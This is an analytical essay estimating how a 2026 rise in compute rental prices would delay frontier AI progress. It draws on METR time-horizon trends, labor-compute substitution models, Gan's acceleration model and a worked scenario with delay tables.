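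Some of the speed-up may come from the way METR measures time horizons. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's time horizon was under 4 minutes, so the trends since 2023 include progress through this easier range. But on newer and harder tasks, time horizons rose from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours in November 2026. They doubled every 4.2 months, even though all of this growth was above the easier range.

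The doubling time also changed by less than 10 percent each time ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026) varied how it treated the human times. One untested source of bias is that METR may have hired better programmers to time the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and could change the trend.

Reinforcement learning is a better explanation. Epoch AI found that the acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check whether an answer is correct. Developers can train models on such tasks at large scale, and they have commercial reasons to put coding first. The speed-up in time horizons may therefore be larger than the speed-up in AI capabilities generally.

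The price rise had no visible effect on AI progress. Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, noted in July that H100 rents had risen 50 percent since December while AI models' time horizons kept doubling every four months. This is only weak evidence that prices don't matter, because developers had bought much of the compute for those models before the rise, and nobody knows how fast progress would have been at lower prices.

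The Whitfill model therefore seems to be missing something that made progress faster in 2025 and 2026. More compute could still help as much as it did before, but when other causes push time horizons up quickly, a given loss of compute takes less time to make up. On the estimates above, a lasting 40 percent price rise eventually shortens time horizons by about 26 percent. That is three months of progress if time horizons double every seven months, or a month and a half if they double every 3.6 months.

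### Can AI labor replace compute?

Whitfill and colleagues leave labor out of the model. They assume that experiments limit the discovery of better methods and that more researchers wouldn't help. That assumption rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their own software faster and faster without more chips. In an appendix, they add human researchers, whose number at OpenAI had grown by a factor of 1.6 a year. Halving the growth of compute then cuts the growth of time horizons by about 45 percent instead of 50.

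AI systems that do research can increase labor much faster than hiring can. Under the appendix's formula, if effective labor grew tenfold a year, slowing compute growth from fourfold to twofold a year would cut time-horizon growth by only about 28 percent.

Some evidence suggests that AI labor has begun to matter this much. Between August and October 2026, METR spent 11 weeks studying research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that faster growth in training compute didn't explain it. METR tentatively attributed 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. Outsiders can't fully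 check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much extra labor such a speed-up would take. Better methods are only one source of progress, so methods would have to improve 2 to 3 times as fast. If labor and experimental compute matter equally, progress in methods is proportional to the square root of each, so labor would have to increase 4 to 9 times (the square of 2 to 3). Cotra guesses that the current figure is about 10, because ideas become harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times.

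Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that when a company's researchers become more productive, it also has good reason to give them more compute for experiments. In his model, progress in methods is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. For methods to improve 2.5 times as fast, labor would have to grow 5.3-fold if compute stayed fixed, but only 2.5-fold if compute grew by the same factor. Tadepalli concludes that AI assistance accounts for less than half of the acceleration. This is compatible with METR's finding about training compute, because he also counts the compute used for experiments. If he is right, expensive compute could slow the acceleration considerably.

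Whether labor can make up for lost compute depends on the elasticity of substitution between them. If it is above 1, a company can fairly easily replace one with the other, but if it is below 1, they are complements, and having plenty of one is of little use without the other. Whitfill and Wu estimate that compute and labor are substitutes at AI companies in one version of their analysis, but complements in another version, which accounts for the need for experiments to grow along with the largest models.

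For a 40 percent price rise, the difference hardly matters at first. It becomes important when AI provides much more labor. In a standard production function that initially gives both inputs equal weight, cutting experimental compute by 29 percent has these effects:

| Elasticity of substitution | Loss of research output today | Loss after labor grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17% | 27% |
| 1 | 15% | 15% |
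| 2 | 15% | 7% |

If labor and compute are complements, a company with ten times as much labor has more ideas than it can test, so losing compute slows its progress more than it would have before the increase in labor. If they are substitutes, the loss has little effect.

Because AI labor also runs on chips, it can replace compute in experiments without replacing as much of the company's total compute.

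### Half the returns to research compute

Models from late 2026 often assume that research speed rises with the square root of research compute, so that four times the compute doubles the speed. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses this elasticity of one half to model a period of rapid progress that begins when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months, with the developer's compute doubling every six months.

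With research compute lower by a factor of p throughout, Gan's formula for the new duration T in months becomes:

2^(T ÷ 12) = 1 + √p × (2^(18 ÷ 12) − 1)

If the price rises 40 percent, T is 19.9 months, a delay of 1.9 months. If the price doubles, T is 22.1 months, a delay of 4.1 months. The simple formula gives delays of 2.9 and 6 months for the same growth in compute. Gan's delays are shorter because the developer starts with its existing capabilities, and the effect of slower research builds up over time. If the price rise lasts only a year, the delay falls to about 0.9 months.

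The estimated delay is not very sensitive to the choice of one half for the elasticity. If Gan's model still took 18 months at full speed, the 40 percent price rise would delay it by 1.2 months with an elasticity of one quarter and by 2.6 months with an elasticity of 1. The delay cannot exceed 2.9 months at any elasticity. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) points out that a developer with growing compute can start late and repeat the original research path with a smaller share of its chips. If it starts a year late, it needs one eighth of its compute instead of one half. Similarly, a developer facing a 40 percent price rise could wait 2.9 months and then follow its original plan exactly.

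Gan assumes the elasticity of one half rather than estimating it. That value is close to the 0.45 in Tadepalli's model and the equal weights in Cotra's, but Cotra also presents hers as a simplification, so the agreement isn't strong evidence that one half is right. The 18 months come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

### Bigger budgets and chips moved from customers

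All these estimates change if the developer spends more. If its budget rises by a factor of m in response to the higher price, the delay is:

delay in years = ln(p ÷ m) ÷ ln(g)

If the price of compute rises by 40 percent, a developer that raises its budget by 40 percent has no delay. One that raises its budget by 18 percent (half the price rise on a logarithmic scale) has half the delay it would have with a fixed budget.

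Leading developers have had money to do this. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) found that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. At the eightfold rate, revenue rises 40 percent in two months. Wiblin reports that Anthropic's gross margin on serving its models also rose from 38 percent to over 70 percent in the year to May 2026, though the later price war probably reduced it.

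A developer may already have planned to spend its growing revenue, so only the spending it adds because of the price rise shortens the delay. When all the leading developers raise their budgets at once, part of the extra spending just pushes the price up further.

A developer can also protect research by serving fewer customers. In 2025 about 60 percent of Anthropic's research and inference spending went to research. If a 40 percent price rise cut its total compute by 29 percent, Anthropic would have to cut the compute it uses to serve customers by 71 percent to keep research compute unchanged. OpenAI spent 74 percent on research in 2024, so even shutting down its products would not have offset the same cut. Smaller shifts are more realistic. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that developers could keep training compute growing fivefold a year for another one or two years, despite slower growth in total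 compute, by giving training a larger share.

High demand leads developers to move chips out of research. In Gan's model, moving half of a developer's research compute to other uses extends the 18-month period by 4.1 months, more than twice the delay from a 40 percent price rise. Outsiders may soon be able to see such shifts, because Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes figures on how the company allocates its compute.

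### A worked scenario

Consider a leading developer in December 2026 whose compute would normally grow fourfold in the coming year.

In this scenario, market rents for compute are 40 percent above their expected path. Demand caused most of the 2026 rise, so the forecaster doesn't also subtract compute to account for missing chips. The rise is a level shock that lasts until at least late 2027.

About half of the developer's compute bill is at market prices, as Anthropic's was in the third quarter of 2026, and the rest is at fixed rates. We assume that the developer adds 10 percent to its planned budget because of the shock, and that its engineers get 3 percent more out of each chip by applying known methods more widely.

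| Step | Calculation | Remaining price factor |
|---|---|---|
| Market price against its expected path | 40 percent higher | 1.40 |
| Share of compute at market prices | 1 + 0.5 × 0.40 | 1.20 |
| Addition to the budget | 1.20 ÷ 1.10 | 1.09 |
| Savings from known methods | 1.09 ÷ 1.03 | 1.06 |

The developer effectively has 5.6 percent less compute. If it cuts research and serving equally, the delay is ln(1.06) ÷ ln(4) years, or about half a month. If it cuts only research, research compute falls by 9 percent and the delay is 0.8 months. If it cuts only serving, compute for customers falls by 14 percent and the next model arrives on time.

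The first column of delays below shows the delay if capabilities advance only as fast as compute allows. The second shows the delay if other causes would keep time horizons doubling every 3.6 months without the shock, and it uses the Whitfill model's estimate of how much compute matters.

| Case | If progress follows compute | If time horizons keep their recent pace |
|---|---|---|
| The budget covers the whole rise | None | None |
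| Main scenario, equal cuts | 0.5 months | 0.3 months |
| Main scenario, research takes the loss | 0.8 months | 0.4 months |
| No extra money or savings, half at market prices | 1.6 months | 0.8 months |
| No extra money or savings, all at market prices | 2.9 months | 1.5 months |
| The same, and chips stop improving for two years | About 10 months | About 5 months |

A leading developer would most likely be delayed by less than a month, and a delay of more than three months would require a trend shock or a serious shortage of chips. But a university that rents chips at market prices on a flat budget would be delayed by about ten months from the price rise alone, because it relies on better chips to catch up.

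The same numbers can be used to estimate the delay to a particular milestone. Month-long tasks take a person about 167 working hours. Starting from 27 hours in November 2026, time horizons must double 2.6 more times to reach that length, which takes until early September 2027 at the recent pace. The main scenario delays this by about a week, and the worst case in the table delays it to late December. That is less than the full five months because the milestone comes too soon for the stall in chips to have its full effect.

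Uncertainty about time horizons is larger than most of these delays. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error in the human times could make time horizons too high or too low by a factor of 2.3, equivalent to more than four months of progress in either direction. AI can also perform much better on benchmarks than at real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's measure with OpenAI's internal data on real research tasks. At 80 percent reliability, the extrapolated time horizon was 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed. Closing that gap would take five doublings, or a year and a half at the recent pace, but Naam found that OpenAI's internal time horizon was growing more slowly.
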